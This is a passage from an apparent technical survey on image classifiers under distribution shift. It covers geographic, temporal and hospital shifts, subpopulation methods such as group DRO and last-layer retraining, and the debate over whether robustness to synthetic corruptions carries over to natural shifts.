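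The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of two models. One had a final layer trained on ImageNet images of the GeoDE classes. The other was CLIP, which learned to match images with captions from the web and can classify images using only the class names.

| Model | Europe | Americas | West Asia | Southeast Asia | East Asia | Africa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-trained | 69.9 | 68.6 | 69.4 | 67.3 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
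| CLIP | 85.8 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 81.9 | 79.9 | 78.7 |

CLIP was far more accurate in every region, but the gap between Europe and Africa was about seven points for both models. The gaps were often larger for individual objects. CLIP recognised 95% of stoves in the Americas and 67% in East Asia, and over 88% of fences in Europe and 60% in Africa. Accuracy varied between regions by more than chance would explain for 31 of the 40 classes, and for 21 classes under a stricter test that accounted for the number of comparisons.

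Stoves with one or two burners came mainly from Africa and Southeast Asia, and houses differed in size and building materials. Adding noise, blur or fog to a picture of a large European cooker does not turn it into a picture of a single-burner stove. A model can learn about these objects only from images or descriptions of them.

### Later years

Koh and colleagues avoid the problem of unequal difficulty where they can. They train one model without data from the new source and another on a mixture that includes some, then test both on images from that source. If both models do badly, the images may just be hard. For example, wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes individual wheat heads harder to pick out whatever the training data.

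FMoW is a dataset of satellite images showing 62 types of building and land use. On images from 2016 onwards, a model trained on images from before 2013 had an accuracy of 32.3% in its worst region. Including some of the later images in the training set raised this to 48.6%. Construction and environmental change alter how places look in satellite images, but a school is still labelled a school, so this shift is mostly in the images.

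In other fields, time may also change the labels. Koh and colleagues note that clinical procedures and the definitions of medical labels change over the years, and that the COVID-19 epidemic affected the distribution of chest X-rays. *Wild-Time* (2022) tested models on later data in six tasks from fields including facial recognition, news and healthcare, and performance fell substantially in all six. Not all the tasks use images, so the result is only partly about vision.

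### New hospitals and new cameras

In Camelyon17, a classifier decides whether small patches of lymph-node tissue contain a tumour. Koh and colleagues trained it on patches from some hospitals and tested it on patches from another. Accuracy was 93.2% on new patches from the training hospitals and 70.3% at the new hospital. The labelling rule is the same everywhere, and half the patches in each set contain tumour, so label frequencies can't explain the drop. Earlier work suggests that the main difference is in how laboratories stain the tissue, which makes this shift unusually close to a corruption. Varying the colours during training or standardising them across images works reasonably well in some settings.

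Koh and colleagues chose the test hospital whose patches looked most distinct, so the loss of 22.9 points is not typical of every new hospital. Results at another unseen hospital were considerably different. The result also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so Koh and colleagues ask researchers to report ten runs on this dataset instead of the usual three.

Even a single laboratory can produce a data-source shift. RxRx1 contains microscope images of cells after 1,139 genetic treatments, and the laboratory repeated the same experimental design in 51 batches. A model was 29.9% accurate on batches it had not seen and 39.8% accurate when its training set included images from the test batches. Temperature, humidity and chemical concentrations may vary slightly between batches. Some of these variations change the cells in the same way as a treatment, so a method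 that removes all differences between batches may also remove the effects of the treatments.

The iWildCam dataset contains about 200,000 photographs of 182 animal species from 323 automatic cameras, with different cameras in the training and test sets. Images from a new camera differ in lighting, colours, angles and vegetation, and they show a different mix of animals, so both the images and the label frequencies shift. Koh and colleagues report the macro F1 score, which accounts for both missed animals and false alarms for each species and then averages over species, so that rare animals count as much as common ones. The score fell from 47.0 on the training cameras to 31.0 on new ones. They assigned cameras to the two sets at random, so the new locations should not be much harder on average.

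### Photographs taken by blind people

Blind people who use recognition software to identify objects can't check their photographs by eye. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) introduced the first public vision dataset of images taken by blind people. Its pictures may be blurred or badly lit, show a finger over the lens, or leave half the object out of the frame. Some of these faults resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions, but others, such as poor framing, do not.

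The objects differ as well. *ORBIT* (2021) collected phone videos from blind and low-vision people for software that learns to recognise a user's own belongings from a few examples. Users chose and named the objects, so a label may refer to one particular set of keys rather than to keys in general. *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used 1,069 of these clips to test models that handle images and text. The objects include television remotes and wallets, but also Braille displays and white canes.

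*Explaining CLIP's performance disparities on data from blind/low vision users* (2023) used ORBIT to separate the effect of the objects from that of poor photography. In each test, CLIP had to pick the right name for an object from 20 options. The object was either an aid for blind people or an ordinary item, and the 19 wrong options were always ordinary items. CLIP recognised the aids less well. Images of both came from the same group of users, so blur and bad framing are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Popular test sets don't contain these aids, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a model can recognise a white cane.

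### Methods for domain generalisation

Domain generalisation methods try to make use of training data from several sources, or domains, to prepare a model for one it has never seen. The usual idea is that anything which works in every training hospital is more likely to work in the next one. Many methods add a penalty to ordinary training and minimise

average loss + λ · penalty

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. CORAL's penalty is large if the network's internal features have different means or covariances in different domains. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead penalises features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. Group DRO has no such penalty and minimises the loss on whichever training domain is currently worst.

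Koh and colleagues compared all three with ordinary training (ERM). The table gives scores on the shifted test sets. In PovertyMap, the task is to estimate household wealth from satellite images of countries absent from training. Its score is the correlation between predicted and surveyed wealth in urban or rural areas, whichever is lower.

| Dataset | Score | ERM | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
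| iWildCam | macro F1 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| Camelyon17 | accuracy (%) | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| RxRx1 | accuracy (%) | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| FMoW | worst-region accuracy (%) | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| PovertyMap | correlation | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Only CORAL on iWildCam beat ordinary training, by just 1.8 points. The differences on Camelyon17 are hard to interpret because results varied so much between runs. One problem on RxRx1 is that the training batches contain different types of cell, so there are good reasons for their features to differ.

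Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had already cast doubt on reported gains from such methods. They noticed that researchers had compared methods using different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. With their DomainBed benchmark, they tested nine algorithms on seven datasets using the same procedure. When carefully implemented, ERM performed as well as the best specialised methods.

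Choosing the settings is a large part of the problem, because a developer must set λ and decide when to stop training without seeing the new domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore consider an algorithm incomplete if it has no rule for these choices. They got better results by choosing settings on held-out data from the training domains than on data from a separate domain. Koh and colleagues found that a separate domain worked as well or better on their datasets. They suggest this may be because their datasets have many similar domains, such as hundreds of cameras, whereas DomainBed's datasets have fewer, less similar ones, such as cartoons and photographs.

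Later comparisons also favour ordinary training. *Wild-Time* compared 13 approaches and found none that was consistently more robust to the passage of time than ERM. *ERM++* (2023) tuned ERM further, partly by averaging a network's weights over the course of training, and reported better results on DomainBed than all the recent methods it was compared with. ERM still isn't robust, since it shows all the losses described above, but a new method should have to beat a well-tuned version of it.

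### Does robustness to one new source carry over to another?

Koh and colleagues trained separate models for each dataset, so their results can't show whether a model that works well on images from later years also works well on images from new places. But they show that time and place can interact. In FMoW, the gap in accuracy between regions appeared only when the test images came from later years, so a developer who compared regions using images from the training years would have missed it. In PovertyMap, the performance gap between urban and rural areas also widened when the test images came from new countries.

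Success with one new source does not always predict success with another of the same type, as the results for the two unseen hospitals in Camelyon17 show. Methods are also inconsistent across shifts. CORAL helped slightly with new cameras but not with new hospitals, laboratory batches or later years.

The evidence of transfer is better between GeoDE and Dollar Street, which both contain household objects from many countries. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that adding GeoDE images to ImageNet training data raised accuracy by 20.9 points on other GeoDE images and by 9.0 points on Dollar Street, so less than half of the gain carried over. In another experiment, a model needed 3,000 GeoDE training images to match the accuracy on Dollar Street that it reached with 250 Dollar Street images. When tested on GeoDE, training on all 4,788 available Dollar Street images gave lower accuracy than training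 on 250 GeoDE images. Data from a related source can help, but a model may need far more of it than of data from the target source.

Some changes of source are mild, so a small drop in performance on a new source doesn't always mean a model is robust. Koh and colleagues chose datasets for their large drops and left out others, including one for recognising objects on the road in different locations, where ordinary models showed no substantial drop.

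## Why do models do worse on some subpopulations, and what helps?

A model can also fail on images from the same source as its training data, if they belong to a small subpopulation.

Subpopulations, which researchers also call groups, fit the same mixture formula as the domains in Koh and colleagues' notation. With P_g for the distribution of images and labels in group g and α_g for the group's share of the data,

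P = Σ_g α_g · P_g

where the shares add up to 1. The average accuracy A is the weighted sum of the group accuracies A_g:

A = Σ_g α_g · A_g

A model that is 97% accurate on a group making up 95% of the data and 60% accurate on the rest has an average accuracy of 0.95 · 97 + 0.05 · 60 = 95.15%. If the two groups are equally common where the model is used, its average accuracy falls to 0.5 · 97 + 0.5 · 60 = 78.5%. If only the smaller group appears, it falls to 60%. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest average accuracy that a change in the groups' shares can produce, provided that the images within each group stay the same.

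Ordinary training (ERM) may neglect small groups because they contribute little to average accuracy. Suppose a small group makes up 5% of the original data, and a change to the model raises accuracy on that group from 60% to 90% but lowers it on the large group from 97% to 95%. Average accuracy on the original data falls from 95.15% to 94.75%, so a developer who looks only at the average would reject the change.

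### Four mechanisms

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish four mechanisms behind subpopulation shift. They describe an image x by its core features x_core, which belong to the object itself, and its attributes a, such as the background. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(y|x) = [P(x_core|y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a|y, x_core) / P(a|x_core)] · P(y)

The first factor is the evidence from the object, which they assume stays the same. The second is what the attributes add, and the third, P(y), is how common the class is. Subpopulation shift changes the last two.

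- **Spurious correlation:** in a set of pet photographs called MetaShift, cats are more often indoors and dogs more often outdoors, so a model may use the room to recognise the cat.
- **Attribute imbalance:** some attributes are much rarer than others. In MIMIC-CXR, a collection of over 300,000 chest X-rays, the largest combination of race, gender and diagnosis makes up 22.6% of the training images and the smallest 2.6%.
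- **Class imbalance:** one label is much rarer than another. Only about 15% of the portraits in CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, show blond hair.
- **Attribute generalisation:** an attribute is missing from training altogether. In NICO++, which shows 60 classes of object in six settings, such as grass, water and dim light, Yang and colleagues removed the rarest pairs of object and setting from the training images and kept them for testing.

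The unseen subclasses in BREEDS also belong to the last type. Many datasets combine several mechanisms, which makes it harder to tell which one a remedy has addressed.

### Waterbirds and CelebA

The best-known test of spurious correlation is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds against land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

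The background is strong evidence in this training set. Suppose a bird's shape alone makes it four times as likely to be a waterbird as a landbird, but the bird appears on land. A land background is 19 times as common behind landbirds as behind waterbirds, so a model that combines the two clues will put the odds at 4 to 19, or a 17% chance of a waterbird. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and water, so the background is no longer evidence and the correct probability is 80%.

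Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on these images in the ordinary way. Average test accuracy was 97.3%, but worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. On CelebA, where the task is to predict hair colour and only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. The networks labelled nearly every training image correctly, including those in the smallest groups, but what they learned from the rare images did not generalize well to new ones.

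Average accuracy on Waterbirds depends on how the groups are weighted. Sagawa and colleagues weighted them by their shares of the training set. Yang and colleagues used the groups' shares of the test set, where unusual backgrounds are common. They report an average of only 84.1% for ordinary training, even though their worst-group accuracy, 69.1%, was higher than Sagawa and colleagues'.

Worst-group accuracy can be low even when the attribute and label are only weakly correlated. Yang and colleagues measured the link between attribute A and label Y by normalised mutual information, 2I(A;Y) / (H(Y) + H(A)), where I is the information the two share and H is entropy. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other. It was 0.67 for Waterbirds and only 0.11 for CelebA, yet CelebA had the lower worst-group accuracy in both studies.

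### Failures in products and medical images

Waterbirds is artificial, but similar gaps exist in commercial software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photo of their face. The highest error rate among the three systems was 34.7% for darker-skinned women, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The study compared combinations of gender and skin type because an average over all women, or over all people with darker skin, would have hidden part of the gap.

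A group on which a model does poorly is harder to find if nobody has labelled it. *Hidden stratification causes clinically meaningful failures in machine learning for medical imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2019) studied diagnostic classes that contain unlabelled subsets. For example, many X-rays of a collapsed lung show the chest drain that doctors insert to treat it. A model can score well by detecting the drain, yet miss the condition in untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The paper reported relative performance differences of more than 20% on clinically important subsets.

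### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss on the worst group:

min_θ max_g E_{(x,y)~P_g} [ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Here θ is the network's weights and ℓ is the loss on one image. The loss on a mixture of the groups is a weighted average of the group losses, so minimising the worst group's loss also minimises the loss on the worst possible mixture.

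The training program keeps a weight for each group. It draws an image, increases the weight of that image's group by an amount that depends on the loss, and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then updates the network by an amount proportional to the group's weight, so groups with high losses gain influence. Training takes less than 5% longer than usual. Every training image needs a group label, but the finished model does not use these labels.

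On its own, this barely works for large neural networks. A network that fits every training image perfectly has almost no loss left to reduce on any group, including the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added strong regularisation, which stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. They tried a much larger ℓ2 penalty on the weights (0.1 or 1.0 instead of the usual 0.0001) and, separately, stopping after one pass through the data. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

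| Regularisation | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Early stopping | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

Regularisation without group DRO lowered accuracy on the worst group. A heavily regularised network can't fit every training image, and with ERM it misclassifies the rare ones. With the strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was 35.7% even on the training images, compared with 97.5% for group DRO.

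Small groups also have larger gaps between training and test accuracy. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of images in the group and C is a constant the developer chooses. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. If C was too large, the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

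The groups used in training don't have to be exactly right to help. In an experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as smiling, which gave 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy over the four real groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when training with the correct groups and 37.8% with ERM.

### Reweighting and resampling

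A simpler remedy is to weight each image by 1/α_g, where α_g is its group's share of the training data, so that every group counts equally in training. If two groups make up 95% and 5% of the data, each image from the small group counts 19 times as much as one from the large group. Developers can also resample the data by drawing from each group with equal probability, or discard images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size.

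Sagawa and colleagues compared ERM, resampling and group DRO after tuning the regularisation for all three. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for resampling and 91.4% for group DRO. On CelebA it was 47.8%, 83.3% and 88.9%. Resampling therefore achieved more than 85% of group DRO's gain over ERM on both datasets. Both methods lowered average accuracy by two to four points.

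Group DRO can do better because equal group weights don't guarantee equal losses. Some groups are harder to learn than others, and group DRO keeps adjusting the group weights to reflect this. Sagawa and colleagues proved that if the loss is a convex function of the network's parameters, some fixed set of group weights gives the same solution as group DRO. The loss of a neural network is not convex, and they constructed a small non-convex example in which no fixed group weights give that solution.

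### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a classifier turns the network's internal features into a score for each class. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that networks trained with ERM often learn good features of the object, but that the last layer gives too much weight to features of the background. If so, changing the last layer's weights is enough to correct the problem.

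Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), begins with ordinary training. Developers then freeze everything except the last layer and train a new one on a small set of images in which the spurious correlation does not hold. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) explains that the new layer is a logistic regression on the frozen features, and that its coefficients determine how much each feature counts towards a class. In the Waterbirds retraining images, a feature that responds to water no longer helps to predict the bird, so its coefficient should shrink. Kirichenko and colleagues report that retraining the last layer of large ImageNet models takes minutes on a single graphics processor and reduces reliance on backgrounds and texture.

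The method can't recover information that the network discards before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that this sometimes includes important attributes. They trained the new classifier on selected features from all layers, and worst-group accuracy improved significantly on several standard benchmarks.

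### Which mechanisms do the remedies address?

Yang and colleagues tested 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, training more than 10,000 models. Six of the datasets contain photographs, three chest X-rays and three text. When group labels were unavailable, the algorithms consistently improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance. They helped little under attribute imbalance and not at all when attributes were absent from training. The pattern was much the same when group labels were available.

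To find out why, Yang and colleagues separately balanced the training of the features and the final classifier. The table shows the change in worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, in percentage points.

| Mechanism | Balancing the features | Balancing the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | −0.4 | −0.4 |

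These results support Kirichenko and colleagues on spurious correlation, where balancing the classifier was enough. Under attribute imbalance, only better features helped, perhaps because the network had seen too few of the rare images to learn what they had in common. Neither kind of balancing can supply images that are missing from the training set. The averages include the text datasets, and they are rough because Yang and colleagues counted each dataset only under its dominant mechanism.

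Two collections of chest X-rays show the contrast between class imbalance and attribute imbalance. In CheXpert, about 90% of the images belong to one of the two classes, and retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. In MIMIC-CXR, the classes are nearly equal in size and the main problem is attribute imbalance. Standard training (ERM) scored 68.6% there, and the best of the other methods scored 68.7%.

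### What happens when group labels are missing?

Hospitals may not record the attributes that matter, and some data is too sensitive to collect. Without group labels, methods such as group DRO can only treat each class as a group. On Waterbirds, this reduced group DRO's worst-group accuracy from 78.6% to 73.1% in tests by Yang and colleagues. Both figures are well below the 91.4% that Sagawa and colleagues reported. Yang and colleagues did not tune the strength of the ℓ2 penalty, which may explain much of the difference.

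Some methods try to identify the weak group automatically. "Just train twice" (JTT) trains an ordinary model, then trains a second one with more weight on the images the first got wrong, on the assumption that these come from minority groups. When its settings were chosen without group labels, JTT scored 71.2% on Waterbirds, compared with 69.1% for ERM, but only 48.3% on CelebA, compared with 57.6% for ERM.

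Retraining the last layer scored 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels, but this method trains the new layer on validation images, which in Waterbirds already show each kind of bird equally often on land and water. Sagawa and colleagues warn that a validation set would normally be as skewed as the training set. On CelebA, which has no such balanced set, the method scored 73.7%, about the same as resampling the classes (74.1%).

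Developers also use group labels to choose a model's settings and decide when to stop training. Yang and colleagues compared several ways to make these choices without group labels. When they chose the model with the best accuracy on its worst class, worst-group accuracy was an average of 2.4 points lower than with the best possible choice. When they chose by overall accuracy, it was 10.2 points lower on average and 30.9 points lower on CheXpert. Measuring worst-class accuracy requires only class labels, so developers can use it on any labeled dataset.

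On several datasets, Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy had lower worst-class precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are right, and worst-class precision is the lowest such share across the classes. For example, a model that labels more X-rays as abnormal may catch more disease in a neglected group, but it will also raise more false alarms. Models with higher worst-group accuracy also tended to be better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right.

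### Many groups at once

Waterbirds and CelebA have only four groups each. Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built *Stylized Meta-Album*, a benchmark with 4,800 groups. They took 12 image collections, ranging from birds to satellite views, and used style transfer to repaint 20 classes from each in 20 styles, such as clouds or Chinese painting.

Each test used K classes and K styles, which gives K² groups. Each class had one dominant style in the training set, which included only a fraction μ of the available images in its other styles. The tests compared seven methods, not including last-layer retraining, on eight of the collections, with K ranging from 2 to 12 and μ from 5% to 20%. All seven methods used group labels to choose their settings, and some also used them in training.

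Balancing the groups by discarding images until all were the same size often matched or beat group DRO, which may give too much weight to small, noisy groups. Knowing the groups mattered most when μ was small, meaning that class and style were strongly correlated.

With 12 classes and 12 styles, no method that trained without group labels was significantly better than ERM on any of the eight collections. Mussard and colleagues suggest that training on more varied images makes a model rely less on style. The design of the test may also be part of the reason. If μ is 10%, the minority styles make up 9% of each class when K is 2 but 52% when K is 12. The spurious correlation therefore weakens as the number of groups grows, which makes the test easier for ERM.

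Worst-group accuracy also becomes less reliable with so many groups. If a model's true accuracy were 80% on every group and the test set had 50 images per group, the lowest measured accuracy would typically be about 74% with four groups and about 65% with 144, purely by chance. On the harder collections, Mussard and colleagues found worst-group accuracies close to zero, which made the methods hard to tell apart.

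They therefore recommend choosing a model's settings by its average accuracy on the three worst groups. They tested this on a collection of textures with the method that discards images to balance the groups, and worst-group accuracy on the test set was higher whenever K was 4 or more. With eight classes and eight styles, even choosing by ordinary accuracy worked slightly better than choosing by worst-group accuracy.

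## Do models made robust to corruptions do better on images from new sources?

Corruption tests are easy to create because a program can make the images from photographs that already have labels. Testing a model on a new source requires finding, filtering and labelling new photographs. If robustness to corruptions carried over to new sources, developers could rely on corruption tests alone.

Two large studies from 2020 seem to give opposite answers. Taori and colleagues found "often little to no transfer" of robustness from synthetic to natural shifts. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues replied that gains on corruptions can carry over to real images. Three members of this team had also helped develop AugMix.

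### The 204-model study

Taori and colleagues tested 204 trained ImageNet models in 213 settings. The collection included 78 ordinary models, 86 with a robustness intervention such as adversarial training or special augmentation, and 30 trained on far more data than the standard ImageNet set. The synthetic tests were corruptions at five severities, stylised images and adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an image to fool a particular model.

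Four of the natural tests were data-source shifts: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, and still frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust. For each, the researchers measured effective robustness, ρ, relative to a line fitted to the ordinary models. The lines fit well. Standard accuracy explained practically all the variation among ordinary models on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and 83% of it on YTBB-Robust, the noisiest of the four.

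They then excluded the ordinary models and checked whether the remaining models that did better on synthetic shifts also had a higher ρ on natural ones. The table gives the correlations.

| Natural shift | Corruptions | Adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| ObjectNet | −0.01 | −0.26 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust frames | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust frames | 0.52 | 0.36 |

The correlation of 0.24 on ImageNetV2 means that robustness to corruptions accounts for only about 6% of the variation in ρ there (0.24 squared is about 0.06). But ρ varied little, since even the models that stood out had a ρ of only one or two points. ImageNetV2 is also a weak test of how well models handle images from a new source, because Engstrom and colleagues traced most of its accuracy drop to the way its images were selected. ObjectNet's images were taken with deliberately varied viewpoints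 and backgrounds, so the correlation of −0.01 there is more informative.

Robustness to some individual corruptions predicted the results better than the average did. Robustness to changes in brightness had a correlation with ρ of 0.56 on ImageNetV2 and 0.48 on ObjectNet, compared with 0.08 and 0.00 for Gaussian noise. But the correlations depend on how the corrupted images were made. For Gaussian blur, the correlation with ρ on ObjectNet was 0.40 when Taori and colleagues used stored image files and −0.07 when they applied the blur in memory. It would be unwise to choose a model based on a correlation that changes so much with a technical detail.

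Even when accuracy under a corruption predicts accuracy under a natural shift, training on that corruption doesn't necessarily help with the shift. A ResNet-50 trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1% in accuracy under saturation changes, compared with 12% for an ordinary model, but across neighbouring video frames it lost 18%, almost as much as the ordinary model's 19%. Another ResNet-50, trained on defocus blur, had a ρ of 1.3 points on ImageNetV2, but its standard accuracy was 31.9% instead of the usual 76%.

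Training on some corruptions did help on the YTBB-Robust video frames. Training a ResNet-50 on JPEG compression raised its accuracy by 6.3 points and gave it a ρ of 5.4, and training on Gaussian noise raised accuracy by 4.0 points. Part of the reason may be that video frames are usually more heavily compressed than photographs. The same training did not help consistently on the other natural shifts.

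Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only intervention that raised ρ on several natural shifts, and it didn't do so reliably. A ResNet-152 trained on about 11,000 ImageNet classes had a ρ of 2.1 points on ImageNetV2, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images had a ρ of −0.2. When Taori and colleagues trained models on random subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell but ρ did not change, so the gains can't come from the number of images alone.

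### The reply

Hendrycks and colleagues objected that existing natural test sets change many things at once in unspecified ways, so they built four new ones.

ImageNet-R contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, toys and origami. ImageNet's annotators were told to accept only photographs, so its training set contains few such images. Real Blurry Images contains 1,000 Flickr photographs found by searching for an ImageNet class name together with the word "blurry".

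The other two datasets have their own training sets and change one attribute at a time. In StreetView StoreFronts, a model must classify pictures of shopfronts into 20 types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies. The training images show shops in the United States, Mexico and Canada, photographed in 2019 with a new camera system. One test set keeps the place and year but uses an older camera, two use images from 2017 and 2018, and one shows shops in France. DeepFashion Remixed contains pictures of clothes and varies their size in the picture, how much of them is hidden, the viewpoint and the zoom.

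The researchers also introduced a new augmentation, DeepAugment. It takes a network that turns one image into another, such as one that compresses or sharpens pictures, and damages it at random, for example by setting some of its weights to zero or reversing their signs. It then passes each training image through the damaged network, which produces an image that still shows the same object but with unusual distortions. The classifier trains on both the distorted images and the originals. Even an untrained network with random weights worked as the source of distortions.

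The table gives error rates for a ResNet-50, in percent. Simulated blur is the average over ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur.

| Training | Simulated blur | Real blur | ImageNet-R | Shops in North America | Shops in France |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 27.2 | 56.7 |
| Speckle noise | 62 | 56.9 | 62.1 | 28.5 | 57.4 |
| Stylised images | 61 | 56.7 | 58.5 | 29.9 | 59.3 |
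| AugMix | 54 | 54.4 | 58.9 | 26.6 | 55.4 |
| DeepAugment | 55 | 54.2 | 57.8 | 30.5 | 59.1 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 51.7 | 53.2 | – | – |

Every method that helped on ImageNet-C, including larger networks and more training data, also helped on real blurry photographs. Adversarial training made results worse on both. The gains were much smaller on real blur: DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error by 20 points on simulated blur but by only 7 on real blur. The test used only 1,000 real images, so a difference of a point or two could be due to chance. The result also covers only blur. In Agnihotri and colleagues' comparison with real weather, performance on simulated fog poorly predicted performance on real fog.

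On ImageNet-R, DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error from 63.9% to 53.2%. This is a large gain on unaltered images, and neither method uses paintings or toys in training. The model still misclassified more than half of the images, compared with 8% of ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes.

The error for shops in France was about twice as high as for shops in North America, whatever the augmentation. Compared with the ordinary network, AugMix cut the error in France by 1.3 points, to 55.4%, while DeepAugment, the best single method on ImageNet-R, raised it by 2.4 points. Changing the camera or the year barely mattered. The ordinary network's error was 28.6% with the older camera and 27.7% and 28.3% for the two earlier years. Hendrycks and colleagues found no consistent visible sign of the camera or year in the images, whereas French shops had noticeably different architecture and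 shopfront designs.

The researchers did not train a model on French shops, so some of the gap may exist because French shopfronts are harder to classify. Augmentation was the only method they tested on this dataset, because they could keep each version of the images for only 30 days. It is therefore unclear whether larger networks or more training data would have helped with the French images.

On DeepFashion Remixed, the score is mean average precision, and higher is better. The ordinary network scored 77.6 on clothes shown as they were in training and averaged 55.1 over the eight changed conditions. AugMix raised these scores to 80.4 and 57.3, so the gap between them hardly changed.

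### How far the two studies agree

Part of the dispute is about versions of the papers. Hendrycks and colleagues made their comparisons with an earlier version of Taori and colleagues' paper. Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R and the DeepAugment models to their tests for the final version.

By their measure, DeepAugment with AugMix gave an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R for a ResNet-50 and 11.2 points for the larger ResNeXt-101. The ResNet-50 figure is close to the 10.7-point fall in error that Hendrycks and colleagues report for that model. Its error on standard images of the same classes barely changed (7.9% before and 8.0% after), so almost none of the gain can be due to better accuracy on those images.

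Taori and colleagues also measured a ρ of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C for the same ResNet-50, slightly more than the 13.3 points for a network trained directly on four of ImageNet-C's corruptions. But DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet. A developer could not have predicted from the corruption score alone which of the natural tests would improve.

Correlations between models follow the same pattern. Across the models with an intervention or extra data, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with ρ on ImageNet-R. The correlation rose to 0.76 when models that used adversarial training or extra data were excluded. So for augmentation and similar methods, the corruption score is a good predictor of performance on renditions.

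The two studies define improvement differently. Hendrycks and colleagues count larger networks among the methods that help on ImageNet-R, because replacing ResNet-50 with ResNet-152 reduced the error from 63.9% to 58.7%. But the larger network also makes fewer mistakes on ordinary photographs. Taori and colleagues would count only the gain, if any, beyond what its higher standard accuracy predicts, and they found that changing the architecture alone produced little such gain. Hendrycks and colleagues use much the same reasoning for DeepFashion Remixed, where they conclude that nothing substantially improved results beyond what performance on the original distribution explained.

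*The Many Faces of Robustness* also calls its results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong given the results for French shops and for clothes. But the results on ImageNet-R do show that training on synthetic changes can help with natural shifts. How much this matters depends on the use. ImageNet-R is natural in the sense that nobody modified the images for the test, but a painting of a lighthouse differs from a photograph in medium, and robustness to that change need not help with photographs of lighthouses in another country.

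### Does corruption training help only with texture?

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that some methods help when texture and local image statistics change, but not when the change is geographic. Local image statistics are patterns among nearby pixels, such as grain, sharpness and brushstrokes. Corruptions change these statistics but not the object, and blurry photographs differ from sharp ones in the same way. Paintings and embroidery also change texture, although they may simplify or exaggerate an object's shape. A photograph of a French bakery, by contrast, may be sharp and well lit but show a building unlike any bakery in the training set.

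This reading fits the main results in both studies. It also fits Camelyon17, where varying the colours of training images helps with differently stained tissue in some settings, and GeoDE, where changes like that could not show a model the shape of a single-burner stove.

DeepFashion Remixed shows that dividing shifts into changes of texture and changes of object is too simple. The garments are of the same types in training and testing, and the researchers designed the test not to alter texture, yet augmentation did not close the gap. Corruption training also seems to help little with changes in pose, size and visibility, such as when a shirt is seen from another angle or is half hidden. Results on ObjectNet, which has rotated objects and varied viewpoints, are the same.

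Augmentations aimed at one of these changes were not much better. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted rectangles from the training images to imitate hidden clothes. This raised the score on heavily hidden clothes from 41.2 to 42.6, but training on stylised images, which does not hide any clothing, raised it to 43.2.

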